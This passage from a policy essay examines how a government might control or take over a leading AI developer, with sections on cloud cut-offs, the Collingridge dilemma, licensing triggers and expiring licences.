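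The scenario is invented, but parts of it are realistic. Short of conscription, no American law can make researchers stay, and many of the best are already rich enough to quit. How much the slowdown matters depends on the size of the lead. If a takeover halved the developer's pace while its rivals carried on as before, they would close a three-month lead in six months and a twelve-month lead in two years. A government that acted only because one company was too far ahead might not mind losing the lead to other American companies.

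Washington would not want to lose the lead to China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on the 32-step network that Mythos Preview had captured. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and captured the whole network once in ten attempts. The Fable 5 order also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power to do this a "kill switch". Allies now have a reason to prefer models that Washington can't turn off, and the best of those are Chinese.

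jhallard also points out that staff are losing their bargaining power as AI takes over more of the research. A laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers will break if the government squeezes it, but one run by 15 executives and a lot of AI would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. If this is right, a government that waited could take over the company without losing much. But the automation that makes the staff dispensable could also give the company an insurmountable lead. By the time a takeover no longer depended on the researchers' goodwill, it might depend on the executives'.

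A company that could ignore a court could also ignore a law nationalising it, because its executives would still control access to its systems even if the state legally owned the shares. Officials might do better to act through the company's suppliers. Many developers rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the state could order those companies, or the electricity supplier, to cut the developer off. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become regulators of a sort, since Amazon's warning led to the Fable 5 order. Cutting off supplies is the most promising answer to resistance, but it would fail against a company that had its own data centres and power plants, or that had hidden copies of its model elsewhere.

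### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

The state can easily control a developer that still needs customers, investors and rented computers, but at that early stage nobody can prove that the developer is dangerous. By the time there is proof, the state may be unable to control it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980.

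Suppose, for illustration, that a company's lead has a 20% chance of becoming dangerous within a year, and that it would then do 100 units of harm if nobody controlled it. A takeover does 10 units of harm itself, whether or not it works. A takeover now would have a 90% chance of working, so the expected harm is 12 units: 10 from the takeover, plus 2 from the chance that it fails and the lead becomes dangerous. If officials wait a year, they can avoid a takeover if the danger isn't real, but if it is, a takeover will have only a 30% chance of working. The expected harm of waiting is 16 units. Acting now is therefore better, but waiting would be better if a takeover did more than 15 units of harm.

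If precautions costing 1 kept a later takeover as likely to succeed as an early one, officials could wait for the evidence and the expected total would fall to 5. The precautions might include a government copy of each new model, inspectors already on site, and a duty on cloud companies to obey a court order to cut off a developer. They would be worthwhile even if they worked much less well, and they leave the company with its owners.

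Congress would have to create these powers in advance and define what triggers them. American policy already defines one trigger. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order of 2 June directed three agencies to set a classified threshold of hacking ability, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Secrecy makes the test harder to cheat, but a company can't easily contest a threshold it isn't allowed to see. Developers of covered models are also only invited, not required, to give the government early access.

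The bill to ban superintelligence has a much stronger trigger. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would need permits for "advanced" AI and would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure to a new secretary of AI. The secretary could redefine "advanced" as the technology improved. That would keep the law up to date, but it would give one presidential appointee great power over who may build AI. Congress could instead specify what the regulator must measure, let the regulator adjust the thresholds, and allow developers to appeal to a court.

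An expiry date limits a power only if someone other than the power's user has to extend it. The power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapsed in 1953, the year the Korean War ended, because Congress did not vote to extend it. A national emergency also lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than forty years.

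Licences to run frontier training could also expire, for example after six months. A developer that turned inspectors away would then lose its permission automatically, and officials would not have to prove in a crisis that its lead was dangerous. The company could still carry on illegally, but its cloud supplier would know that the licence had run out. However, every developer, including those with no lead, would have to satisfy the regulator twice a year, and a hostile administration could delay the renewal of any company it disliked. A court would therefore need the power to extend a licence while it heard the company's complaint.
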